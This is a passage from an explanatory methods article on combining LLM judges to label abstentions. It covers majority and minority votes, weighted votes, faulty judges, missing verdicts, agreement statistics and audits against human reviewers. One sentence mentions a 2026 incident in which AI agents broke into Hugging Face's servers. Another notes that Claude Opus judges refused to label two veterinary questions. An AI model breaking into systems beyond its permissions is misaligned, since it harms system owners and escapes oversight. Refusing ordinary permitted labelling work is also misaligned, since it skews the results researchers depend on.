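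The final labels are the same as if all three judges had voted on every reply, so the majority formula still applies. How much work this saves depends on how often the first two judges disagree. The invented judges from the first table would disagree on 35% of abstentions and 4% of other replies. If 300 of 1,000 replies were abstentions, the third judge would read about 134 replies.

Researchers lose some information in exchange. If the first two judges both miss an abstention, the third is never given the reply. A full panel would also have mislabelled the reply, but its vote might have been two to one, and researchers could have sent split votes like this to a human reviewer.

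### Letting a minority decide

If most judges miss most of the cases that matter, a majority vote will miss those cases too. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a "minority veto", which rejects a comment as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges mark it invalid. This raised the share of invalid comments caught from 19.2% to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. They mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments were valid. After they had repaired as many unreadable verdicts as they could, the largest error in this estimate was 2.8 percentage points with the minority veto and 4.8 with a majority vote.

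The panel's error is only 2.8 points, even though it misses 69% of the invalid comments, because two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so the misses added about 5.2 points to the share judged valid, while wrongly rejecting 4.5% of the valid comments removed about 4.2. The same panel would do badly on a model with many more invalid comments. If 30% were invalid and the judges made mistakes at the same rates, the panel would judge 88% of the comments valid when the true figure was 70%.

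Under the equivalent rule for abstention, a reply would count as an abstention once a fixed minority of judges had marked it as one. On a panel of three, that minority can only be one judge, which is the "any one" row of the first table. Larger panels allow other minority thresholds, but the best one depends on how common abstentions are and how often the judges wrongly mark answers as abstentions. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose four votes, and a threshold that suits one tested model may not suit another that abstains much more or less often.

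### Weighting the votes

If researchers have human reference labels, they can give better judges more influence. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) studies panels that choose the better of two replies, and weights each judge by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of labelled cases the judge gets right. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% judge can outvote two 70% judges. A judge that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so the panel counts its vote as evidence for the opposite answer.

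Li's method then uses the labelled data to convert the weighted vote into a probability and correct that probability for remaining bias. On all four benchmarks, keeping every judge gave more reliable probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. Without the correction, dropping weak judges sometimes gave more accurate verdicts.

One accuracy figure per judge isn't quite enough for abstention, because a judge's "yes" and "no" can carry very different amounts of information. The invented judges from the first table mark 77% of abstentions and 2% of other replies. Their "yes" is 38.5 times as likely for an abstention as for an answer (0.77 ÷ 0.02), while their "no" is only 4.3 times as likely for an answer as for an abstention (0.98 ÷ 0.23). If the judges err independently, one "yes" and two "no" votes together favour abstention by about two to one, before accounting for how common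 abstentions are.

| Share of replies that are abstentions | Probability of abstention after one "yes" and two "no" votes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 48% |
| 50% | 68% |

When only one judge votes "yes", meaning that the reply is an abstention, a majority rule labels the reply as an answer. If half of all replies are abstentions, most of these labels would be wrong, and accepting a single "yes" would be more accurate. This is partly because the false-positive rate is very low. A lone "yes" would be weaker evidence from a judge that more often marked answers as abstentions.

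Estimating separate weights for "yes" and "no" also takes more labels. Kirichenko and colleagues used 150 of their 300 labelled replies to develop the AbstentionBench judge and the other 150 to test it. If 50 of the 150 development replies were abstentions, an estimated recall of 77% would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

### One faulty judge

A judge can also fail outright, for example by giving every reply the same score or by producing output that the scoring software can't read. Acharya and colleagues prove that one such judge can make a panel's average score arbitrarily wrong, however large the panel, if there is no limit on how far the faulty scores can be from the truth.

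Even on a scale with limits, one wrong score can shift the average substantially. If two judges give a reply 3 out of 4 and the software records a zero for the third judge, the average is 2. Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance from the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median, which is 3 in this example. In one experiment, when they replaced 30% of the scores from three small judges with extreme values, the typical error was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average.

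The result about unlimited error doesn't apply to yes-or-no verdicts, because a vote can only be 0 or 1. Taking the median still works, and a panel like TRAPSBench's already does this, because the median of three votes coded 0 and 1 is the majority verdict. Acharya and colleagues note that with votes, fewer than half of the judges may be faulty, which means at most one on a panel of three.

This protection works only when the other two judges agree on the right verdict. If one judge always answers "no", both of the others must answer "yes" for the panel to mark an abstention. With a recall of 77% each, they do so for only 59% of abstentions, so the panel's recall falls from 87% to 59%, below the 77% of a single working judge. If the faulty judge always answers "yes", one more "yes" is enough, so recall rises to 95% and the false-positive rate to 4%. Comparing how often each judge answers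 "yes" before combining the votes would reveal either fault.

### Missing votes and ties

Missing verdicts are common enough to affect a count. Jain and colleagues initially couldn't use 9.7% of their judges' verdicts, usually because the judge had not reproduced the comment or line number it was grading. Acharya and colleagues found average failure rates of 0.6% and 3.4% on two benchmarks, and their smallest judge failed 33% of the time on the harder one. Forcing judges to follow a fixed format, as Pramono and colleagues do, should prevent most malformed verdicts, but verdicts can still be lost when a connection drops.

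A voting rule can handle missing verdicts in ways its designers didn't intend. One rule might label a reply an abstention if at least two of three judges vote "abstention", and otherwise an answer. Another might label it an answer if at least two vote "answer", and otherwise an abstention. The two rules give the same labels when all three judges vote, but the first counts a missing vote as "answer" and the second counts it as "abstention". Suppose again that 30% of replies are abstentions and that 9.7% of the invented judges' votes are missing at random. The first rule would give a judged abstention rate of 23% and the second 29%, compared with 26% if no votes were missing.

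Jain and colleagues' majority rule was sensitive to missing verdicts because it required 8 of 14 votes for "valid" and labelled everything else invalid. Its largest error was 14.8 percentage points with the original data. This fell to 4.8 points after they repaired the verdicts, for example by matching near-identical comments, and reduced the missing share to 3.5%. The minority veto was much less sensitive because it counted only explicit votes for "invalid".

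Another option is to ignore missing votes, as Li does, and use only the remaining ones. This works well with a large panel, but a panel of three that loses a vote has two left and may tie. The effect also depends partly on which judge's vote is missing. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges decide whether answers meet a list of requirements. When its developers removed GPT-5.4, the remaining two judges disagreed on 22.0% of the items, about twice as often as when they removed either of the others. GPT-5.4 was between the other two in strictness, so removing it left the strictest and the most lenient judges.

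When a judge returns no verdict, the simplest remedy is to ask it again. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests how AI advice treats a user's religion, used two judges for 99,900 items and resubmitted every item for which one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had returned nothing. Only two verdicts were still missing afterwards, and the other judge's score was used for those. The paper reports the average of the two judges' scores, which avoids ties. With yes-or-no votes, averaging would count each reply the judges disagreed on as half an abstention. The judged rate would then be the average of the two judges' rates, without the improvement that a majority can bring.

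A full panel of three judges can also tie if the labels are full, partial and no abstention, since each judge may choose a different one. The labels have a natural order, so the panel can take the middle one, partial abstention. Separate majority votes on whether the model abstained at all and whether it abstained fully would give the same result.

Dropping replies that lack a full set of verdicts is safe only if those replies are a random sample. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), every refusal by a judge came from Claude Opus models and concerned the same two veterinary questions, while the GPT judges scored the same replies. Non-random refusals are a particular risk in studies of abstention, because the topics that lead a judge to refuse may also lead the tested model to refuse. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 replies are abstentions and that one judge refuses to label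 40 replies on sensitive topics, 30 of which are abstentions. Dropping those 40 would leave 270 abstentions among 960 replies, so even perfect judges would report a rate of 28% instead of 30%.

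## What does agreement among judges show?

Researchers don't need to label any replies by hand to calculate how often a panel's judges agree, and they often report the result as evidence that the labels are reliable. The figure depends heavily on the statistic they choose, and even perfect agreement doesn't show that the labels are right.

### Four agreement statistics

Percentage agreement is the share of replies to which the judges give the same label. With three judges, it can mean the share on which all three agree (unanimity) or the average agreement between pairs of judges. A two-to-one vote breaks unanimity, but one of the three pairs still agrees. If the judges split two to one on 10% of replies, unanimity is 90% and pairwise agreement is 93.3%.

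Percentage agreement can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two judges ignore the content of the replies and each mark a random 2% of them as abstentions. They will agree on 96% of replies, almost always because both have said "answer". Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

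Observed agreement here means pairwise agreement. Chance agreement is the probability that two votes drawn at random from all the votes on all the replies would match. If a share *p* of the votes are for abstention, this probability is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With three judges and two labels, the formula simplifies to:

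κ = 1 − (2/3 × share of replies not unanimous) / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

The top of the fraction is how often pairs of judges disagreed, and the bottom is how often they would disagree by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha also divides observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. Unlike Fleiss' kappa, it can handle missing votes, and on a five-point scale it can treat scores of 2 and 3 as closer than scores of 1 and 5. For yes-or-no labels with no missing votes, alpha and kappa are almost identical on any sizeable sample, so a high alpha doesn't independently confirm a high kappa.

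Kappa can be low even when judges agree on nearly everything, because a rare label also makes chance agreement high. Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative. It uses the same basic formula as kappa, but for two labels it sets chance agreement at 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of all the judges' labels that are abstentions. When abstentions are rare, this value is close to zero, so AC1 stays close to percentage agreement.

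### Why 99.3% can look worse than 99.5%

Pramono and colleagues report unanimity and Fleiss' kappa for each part of their video benchmark, TRAPSBench. For videos that end before the outcome is clear, their three judges were unanimous on 99.5% of replies, and kappa was 0.985. For the answerable versions of the same scenes, the judges were unanimous almost as often, on 99.3% of replies, but kappa was only 0.855.

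The simplified formula shows why. On the answerable videos, 0.7% of replies were not unanimous, so pairs of judges disagreed 0.47% of the time. A kappa of 0.855 means that this is 14.5% of the disagreement expected by chance, so chance disagreement is 3.2% and *p* is about 1.6%. The same calculation gives a *p* of about 13% for the videos that end too early. The judges had many more abstentions to agree on there, so their agreement was less likely to be due to chance.

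The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures. Pramono and colleagues don't report the pooled abstention rates, and with rounding alone, the 13% could be anything from about 11% to 15%.

| Replies about | Unanimous | Fleiss' kappa | Implied share of votes for abstention | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable videos | 99.3% | 0.855 | 1.6% | 0.995 |
| Videos that end too early | 99.5% | 0.985 | 13% | 0.996 |
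| Videos with a wall hiding the outcome | 95.5% | 0.908 | 21% | 0.955 |
| Questions with a false premise | 88.3% | 0.842 | 44% or 56% | 0.846 |

The judges split on 11.7% of replies to questions with a false premise, such as one about a ball of a colour that isn't in the video. This is about 17 times the rate on the answerable videos, yet the two kappas differ by only 0.013. Anyone comparing only the kappas would conclude that the judges found the two sets about equally difficult. Pramono and colleagues also hide this difference by describing all their kappas as near-perfect agreement.

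The low kappa on answerable videos is still a useful warning, because the 99.3% agreement comes mostly from ordinary answers that are easy to judge. Out of 1,000 replies about these videos, the judges would split on 7, and at least one judge would mark roughly 20 as abstentions. They therefore split on about a third of the replies that any of them considered an abstention, compared with about 4% for the videos that end too early.

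AC1 doesn't show this. It is 0.995 for the answerable videos and 0.996 for those that end too early. In an extreme invented case, three judges each mark 5 of 1,000 replies as abstentions, and no two mark the same reply. AC1 is 0.99, while kappa is about zero. AC1 is suitable for measuring how often judges give the same label overall, but when abstentions are rare, kappa is more informative about whether judges recognize the same ones. Publishing the unanimity rate and the share of votes for abstention alongside either statistic would let readers calculate the other statistic.

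### Agreement is not accuracy

If two judges give different labels to the same reply under the same rule, at least one of them is wrong. A two-to-one vote therefore contains at least one wrong label out of three. The judges split this way on 11.7% of replies to the false-premise questions, so their average error rate on those questions was at least a third of that, or 3.9%. This assumes that every reply has one correct label, which may not hold for the most ambiguous ones.

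Agreement sets no corresponding maximum on error. If three judges all missed the same abstentions, kappa would be 1 however many they missed. Shared errors are also hard to detect when agreement is imperfect. If three judges each independently mislabelled 4.1% of replies, they would split on 11.7% and the majority would be wrong on 0.5%. If all three also mislabelled the same 3% of replies, the majority would be wrong on about 3.5%, while unanimity would rise slightly, from 88.3% to 88.7%.

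Pramono and colleagues report that every pair of judges on TRAPSBench's panel agreed on more than 88.5% of replies in every part of the benchmark. A pair's agreement could have been close to that figure only on the false-premise questions, where the panel split on 11.7% of replies. If the lowest pair did agree on about 88.5% of replies to these questions, its two judges disagreed on about 11.5%, which is nearly every split vote. The third judge would then have decided the label in nearly all of those votes.

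Judges from different companies can also make the same mistake by misreading the same instruction. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found an example while testing judges on a medical benchmark. One criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. They gave the judges an invented reply made up entirely of follow-up questions, and both Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna marked the criterion as met. Claude correctly explained that the reply should fail, but gave the opposite verdict. An abstention prompt worded "Did the model fail to answer?" carries a similar risk, because "yes" means there was no answer.

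### Clearer instructions, same distance from people

Han and Kim tested whether clarifying the instructions that judges disagree on brings the judges closer to human reviewers. Their panel consisted of three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim split the scoring instructions of three existing benchmarks into clauses and used a fifth of the data to find the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses, using examples of disputed items and the judges' explanations but no human labels. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

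The clearest result came from SummEval, a collection of news summaries that experts had scored from 1 to 5. Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the other clauses left it almost unchanged at 0.572. Agreement with the experts barely changed. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, went from 0.501 to 0.494. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.037 to 0.021, so a small improvement or a slightly larger decline remains possible.

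On the other two benchmarks, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with people changed enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance. On the medical benchmark, they had rewritten only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those 5 covered 15% of the test items, so the rewriting could have had only a small overall effect. On all three benchmarks, rewriting the disputed clauses led to slightly lower agreement with people than rewriting random ones, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

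Han and Kim suggest that the editor may settle an ambiguity in a way that the human annotators did not intend. Hedged answers in abstention tests are an obvious example. If a rule doesn't cover "I'm not certain, but I think it's 15 June", judges will probably disagree on it. They would agree more if the rule counted such replies as answers, as in TRAPSBench, but also if it counted them as abstentions, so the increase in agreement can't show which version the researchers need. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using the original annotation instructions or a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

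Replacing some of a panel's judges can also change its agreement substantially, even when the replies and instructions stay the same. On SummEval, three Claude judges agreed more closely (an average kappa of 0.707, weighted for the size of disagreements) than three small judges from different companies (0.578). The two groups differ in model size as well as company, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shared developer.

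### Agreeing on order but not on level

Judges can agree about which replies deserve higher scores without agreeing on the scores themselves. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) had language models predict how 14 historical writers would react to situations from their autobiographies. Five judges then scored each prediction from 1 to 5 against the relevant passage. For every pair of judges, the rank correlation (Spearman's rho, where 1 means an identical order) was between 0.86 and 0.93. But Krippendorff's alpha was 0.659, just below the conventional minimum of 0.667 for substantial reliability.

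Two Gemini judges gave scores about one point higher on average than the other five, and including them lowered alpha to 0.535. Gulaya had already left them out of the main panel after a test with invented replies, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a word-for-word copy of the correct passage an average of 4.15 out of 5. Using a different software package also moved the five-judge alpha from just below the threshold to just above it, at 0.668.

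To measure an abstention rate, judges need to agree on how evasive a reply must be to count as an abstention. Suppose two judges would rank 100 replies identically from most to least evasive, but one counts the top 20 as abstentions and the other the top 40. Their abstention rates are then 20% and 40%, and their kappa is about 0.5, despite the identical rankings. If each judge is equally strict with every tested model, the two might still agree about which model abstains more often, so a ranking of models can be more reliable than the rates behind it.

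Gulaya similarly argues that disagreement over middle scores affects all experimental conditions equally and so doesn't distort comparisons between them. A later audit of the same data weakens this argument. The lowest score covered both refusals and wrong predictions, but judges sometimes gave refusals a 2 or a 3. Longer replies also scored higher, but only when the models had received no background information. According to Gulaya, both problems inflated scores most when models had no background information, so the study probably underestimates the benefit of providing it. In another study, the same problems could exaggerate a difference. The study had no human labels, so the high rank correlations can't rule out errors that all the judges share.

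### Does disagreement mark the doubtful replies?

Even if agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, a split vote might show which replies need a second look. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested a related idea with a wargame, a simulated crisis based on the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Players stated their odds of success for 378 actions, a referee set a target number for each, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and compared the game's original rulebook with a panel of four models from different companies, whose median estimate set the target.

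The panel reversed the rulebook's outcome for 40 of the 378 actions. Epstein expected more reversals where the panel's members disagreed most, but found almost no relationship.

| Gap between the highest and lowest estimate of success | Actions | Outcomes reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 percentage points | 44 | 9.1% |
| 15 to 35 points | 248 | 10.9% |
| Over 35 points | 86 | 10.5% |

The correlation between the size of the gap and whether the outcome changed was 0.02. This is weak evidence about abstention panels. A changed outcome means that the panel departed from the rulebook, and nobody knows which of the two was right. Four judges can also disagree widely while their median stays close to the rulebook's target, and even a large change in the target changes the outcome only if the die roll falls between the old and new targets.

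In a yes-or-no panel, a split vote is more informative than a unanimous one because at least one judge must be wrong. Split votes reveal more of the panel's errors when the judges err independently. In the earlier example with a 4.1% error rate, a person who reviewed only the split votes would find 99% of the majority's errors. If the judges also shared errors on 3% of replies, that person would find only about 13%, so researchers would need to check some unanimous labels too.

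Some disagreement also comes from randomness within each judge. Epstein reran each single judge on the same actions. When a judge only adjusted the rulebook's target, a second run changed 2.9% of outcomes for Claude Opus 5 and 6.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the judges chose the target themselves, these figures rose to 15.9% and 13.5%. Under this freer method, replacing one judge with the other changed 17.5% of outcomes, about 3 points more than the average change from rerunning a judge. That difference is uncertain because there were only nine games. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two models was inconsistency within each of them. The judges in TRAPSBench also generated text with some randomness, so running each one twice would show how much of their disagreement has the same cause.

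### Judges that decline to rule

Epstein also asked every member of the panel for a confidence score and treated anything below 0.4 as "not sure". None of the 1,511 rulings scored that low; the lowest score was 0.56 and the average was 0.76. The option to decline therefore had no effect, even though two of the panel's four models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had been inconsistent when Epstein ran them more than once as single judges. A higher cut-off would have made some judges decline, but without correct answers Epstein had no way to choose one that separated good rulings from bad.

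Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human labels to set the confidence threshold a judge must reach for its verdict to count. Each judge decides which of two replies is better. On a calibration set labelled by people, the researchers start with a very strict threshold and gradually lower it. At each step, they calculate how often the judge disagrees with the human labels among the verdicts that would count, and add a margin for the limited sample. They stop before this upper estimate exceeds the error rate they will tolerate.

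The margin can change whether a threshold is acceptable. Suppose researchers want at most 10% disagreement, and the judge accepts 200 calibration cases at one threshold. If it disagrees with people on 10 of them (5%), the 90% upper limit on its true disagreement rate is about 7.6%, so the threshold is acceptable. If it disagrees on 15 (7.5%), the upper limit is about 10.5%, so the threshold is too low even though the observed rate is below 10%.

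With a chosen probability such as 90%, the threshold is guaranteed to keep the judge's agreement with people at or above the target among the cases it accepts. The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the new ones, which would fail if researchers calibrated the judge on a model that answers plainly and then used it on one that hedges. It also assumes that the error rate tends to rise as the threshold falls. The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of human annotators, so any mistakes in their labels carry over.

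These assumptions don't require the confidence score to be accurate, but a poor score makes the method less useful because the judge has to decline more cases. In tests with 2024 models, Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence was much too high and separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones little better than chance. They got better results by showing the judge examples from several human annotators in turn and measuring how consistently it chose the same reply. This halved the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with people.

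In the main experiment, the judges compared pairs of summaries. A small model judged each pair first. If its confidence was too low, the case went to a larger model, and then if necessary to GPT-4-turbo. With a target of 90% agreement and 500 calibration cases, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials with different random splits of the data, but gave a verdict on only 55.7% of cases on average. GPT-4-turbo never reached the target when it judged every case. When it could decline cases, using a threshold set as if its confidence were accurate, it gave a verdict on 89.6% of them and met the target in only 42% of trials.

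Applying this method to abstention would leave some replies unlabelled. If a judge accepted 557 of 1,000 replies and correctly marked 100 of them as abstentions, the abstention rate among accepted replies would be 18%, but the overall rate could be anywhere from 10% to 54%, depending on the 443 replies it declined. Those replies are unlikely to be a random sample, since hedged and partial answers are most likely to cause doubt. People or another judge would still have to label them.

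A judge can agree with people on most accepted replies and still miss every abstention. If 5% of accepted replies are abstentions, a judge that labels every reply an answer agrees with people 95% of the time, which meets a 90% target. Researchers would need separate limits on the share of true abstentions missed and the share of other replies wrongly marked as abstentions, with enough human-labelled examples of each kind of reply to check them.

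## How is a judge checked against human review?

Human reference labels can show how often a judge is wrong, but the measured error rate depends on which replies the reviewers read, what they know while labelling, and how they settle disagreements.

### From the labelling rule to the final test

The first step is to write the labelling rule and give the same version to the reviewers and the judge. Otherwise, a difference in definition, for example over hedged answers, would look like a mistake by the judge.

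Researchers then draw a sample from the replies that the study will report on. The sample should cover every tested model and every prompt format, because a judge that correctly labels one model's plain "I don't know" may do worse on another model's indirect wording.

Reviewers should label each reply without seeing the judge's verdict. A visible verdict can sway them in doubtful cases, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Hiding the tested model's name keeps the reviewers' expectations about that model out of their labels.

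At least two people label each reply independently, and the researchers calculate their agreement before any discussion, because discussion would bring agreement near 100% even if the rule were unclear. Low agreement suggests that the rule is unclear or the reviewers are careless, and a judge can't match labels that people can't reproduce.

Reviewers can settle disputes by majority vote, by discussion, or by asking another person to decide. A vote is quick, but if two of three reviewers miss the same thing, the error remains. Discussion can correct such errors, although the most confident reviewer may persuade the others just because they sound sure.

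Finally, the researchers adjust the judge's prompt using one part of the labelled replies and report the judge's accuracy on the rest, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with their two sets of 150. Suppose a judge makes 10 mistakes on the first part and the researchers add a sentence to the prompt to address each one. The judge might then make only one mistake on the first part but seven on the second. The result on the second part is a better guide to the judge's accuracy on the thousands of other replies in the study.

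### Which replies should people label?

In an invented example, a judge marks 1,000 of 10,000 replies as abstentions. It is right about 900 of these and misses another 270, so its precision is 90% and its recall is 77% (900 of 1,170). The researchers don't know these figures and can get human labels for only 200 replies. They could choose the 200 at random or stratify by verdict, taking 100 replies that the judge marked and 100 that it didn't. The table shows typical results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

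| Sample | Abstentions among marked replies | Abstentions among unmarked replies | Estimated precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 of 20 | 5 of 180 | 90% (68–99%) | 78% (56–93%) |
| Stratified by verdict | 90 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 90% (82–95%) | 77% (54–94%) |

A random sample estimates every error rate without further calculation, but it contains few abstentions when they are rare. The stratified sample estimates precision more exactly because it contains five times as many marked replies. It doesn't improve the recall estimate here, because that estimate depends on just three misses.

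The stratified sample also needs weights. Each marked reply represents 10 replies in the study and each unmarked reply represents 90, so the three missed abstentions represent 270. Without weights, the judge would seem to have found 90 of 93 abstentions, a recall of 97%. Researchers can also use the weights to correct the judged rate.

A third option is to have people label only the replies on which two judges disagree. This finds mistakes efficiently and shows which judge is usually right when they disagree, but it can't measure either judge's overall accuracy. The sample leaves out the easy replies that both judges label correctly, which makes both look worse, and it also leaves out the mistakes they share.

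### Repairing the rule before testing the judge

Liu and colleagues checked the judge for AgentAbstain, their benchmark of agent tasks, in two stages. In the first, the three rounds of prompt revision already described, two of the researchers read the judge's output and changed its instructions when they found errors. Reading the verdicts made sense at this stage because it helped them find out why the judge failed. The reviewers' labels from these rounds would be poor evidence of the judge's accuracy, though, because the reviewers had seen its verdicts and revised the prompt in response.

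For the formal test, Liu and colleagues collected 200 replies to 100 pairs of tasks spread across the benchmark's eight scenarios. The replies came from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. Three of the researchers independently labelled whether the agent had abstained, and the majority label became the reference. Three people outside the project later labelled 80 replies to 40 other pairs of tasks.

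| | Researchers | Outside annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 200 | 80 |
| All three annotators agreed | 91.5% | 93.8% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.903 | 0.920 |
| Share labelled as abstentions | about 32% | 40% |
| Judge wrongly marked an abstention | 4 | 1 |
| Judge missed an abstention | 0 | 1 |

The round with outside annotators matters because people who have spent weeks refining a rule may share assumptions that the rule doesn't state. The new annotators agreed with one another as well as the first group did, and the judge differed from their majority about as rarely (2.5% of replies, compared with 2% in the first round).

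In the first round, the judge also agreed with the majority slightly more often than the average annotator did. The annotators split on 17 of the 200 replies, with one person outvoted each time, so the average annotator differed from the majority on between five and six replies, while the judge differed on four. This comparison slightly favours the annotators, because their own votes helped to form the majority.

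Two details of the design could make the judge look better than it is. The benchmark has only 263 pairs, and each revision round also used 100. Unless the researchers excluded those pairs from the formal test, some of its tasks had probably already influenced the prompt. The outside annotators also rated whether each task was well designed, so they had to know which version called for abstention, and the judge's prompt contains the same information. If knowing this swayed both the annotators and the judge on borderline replies, they would agree more often without the labels being more accurate.

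The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the 17 tested models, so Liu and colleagues gave the same prompt to two judges from other companies and compared all three with the human labels on 277 replies from the two rounds. GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 97.1%, GLM-5 on 94.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 87.7%. (GPT-5.4's score implies eight disagreements, two more than the total reported for the two rounds.) A majority vote of the three judges matched on 94.6%, so adding the two weaker judges made the labels worse. The comparison may favour GPT-5.4 if the researchers revised the prompt in response to its mistakes, but they needed the human labels to discover that the panel was less accurate than its best member.

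### What a sample without misses leaves open

About 32% of the 200 replies in the first round were abstentions, or roughly 64, and the judge found them all. This doesn't establish that it never misses one. If a judge misses a share *m* of abstentions, the probability that it misses none of *n* is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is therefore:

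*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 64 abstentions this is 4.6%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of abstentions.

| Abstentions checked, none missed | Miss rate still compatible | Random replies needed if 10% are abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 300 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 600 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3,000 |

How precisely a human check can estimate a judge's recall depends on how many abstentions it includes. If a study checks 200 random replies from a model that abstains 5% of the time, only about 10 will be abstentions. A judge that finds all 10 could still miss a quarter of the model's abstentions overall.

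In the outside round, the judge missed one of about 32 abstentions. That result alone is compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. Combining the two rounds gives one miss in about 96 abstentions and an upper limit of about 5%, almost the same as the limit from the first round alone.

These limits assume that the replies are independent draws from the population of interest. The human labels covered three of the 17 tested models, and the judge could miss more abstentions by one of the others if its style is different. Checking each model separately would require far more labels. For example, a judge that makes one mistake on 20 replies from a model has an observed error rate of 5%, but its true rate could be above 20%.

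### A language model as the second reviewer

Small projects may not have three annotators. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether language models follow an instruction to answer only if their chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold. Moon, the paper's only author, used a separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, as the second reviewer.

The tested models were 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of training. The main grader, Qwen3-30B, used a version of the SimpleQA template to label each reply correct, wrong or not attempted. Moon also wrote a rule-based grader. It counts a reply as an abstention if the first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure" or "cannot answer", and otherwise looks for an accepted answer in the text.

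For the audit, Moon chose 20 random replies from each of the 12 versions, plus five more from each version on which the main grader and the rule-based grader disagreed. Moon and Claude each labelled all 300 without knowing the model, its training stage, the prompt or the graders' verdicts. They agreed on 97.3%, and Moon then decided the eight disputed cases. The table also includes gpt-oss-20b, a second language model that Moon tried as a grader.

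| Agreement with the final labels | 240 random replies | 60 disputed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Main grader | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Rule-based grader | 83.8% | 10.0% |

The rule-based grader matched the final labels on about 201 of the 240 random replies but only 6 of the 60 disputed ones. The second figure is low because Moon selected replies on which the two graders disagreed, and the main grader is usually right, so the rule-based grader is usually wrong when they disagree. Pooling the two samples would give the rule-based grader an accuracy of 69%, but that figure would depend on how many disputed replies Moon chose to include.

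The disputed replies show that the main grader deserves more trust when the two graders disagree. It was right on 52 of the 60 replies, the rule-based grader was right on 6, and neither was right on 2. Both can be wrong in the same dispute because there are three possible grades, not just "abstention" and "not an abstention".

The rule-based grader is probably weak largely because it checks only the first sentence. Under the prompt used for the random sample, the main grader classified an average of 7.7% of replies as abstentions that had no listed phrase in their first sentence. A different prompt, which allowed only an answer or "I abstain", raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The random sample included no replies to that prompt, but they are easier to grade, and the two graders disagreed about abstention on only 0.4% of them.

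The second reviewer, Claude, is a language model, but its labels could have changed at most eight of the final ones, because Moon labelled every reply before the comparison and reconsidered only eight. Still, the main grader made only about seven mistakes on the random sample, so even a few changed labels could noticeably affect its measured error rate. Claude matched 99.2% of the final labels for the random sample, but Moon points out that this isn't an independent result, because Claude's labels had contributed to the final ones.

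A more serious limitation is that only one person labelled the replies. The 97.3% agreement is between a person and a language model, so it can't show whether two people would apply the rule in the same way. If Moon and Claude made the same mistake in reading a reply, the procedure would not have revealed it.

The three grades also make the audit less informative about abstention, because the 97.1% accuracy includes mistakes about whether an answer was right. Anywhere from none to all of the seven mistakes could be missed abstentions, and the accuracy figures don't show how many were.

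### Comparing the judge with one more annotator

Accuracy against a majority label is hard to interpret alone. If people often disagree about a task, a judge that matches the majority on 85% of replies may be as good as any reviewer, while on an easy task the same figure would be poor. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with each human annotator in turn. Their test has five steps:

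1. Leave out one annotator. For each reply, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the judge, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out.
2. Calculate the share of replies on which the judge's figure is at least as high as the person's, and the share on which the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus ε, an allowance for the judge being cheaper than a person.
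4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for running several tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the proportion of annotators against whom the judge succeeds. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

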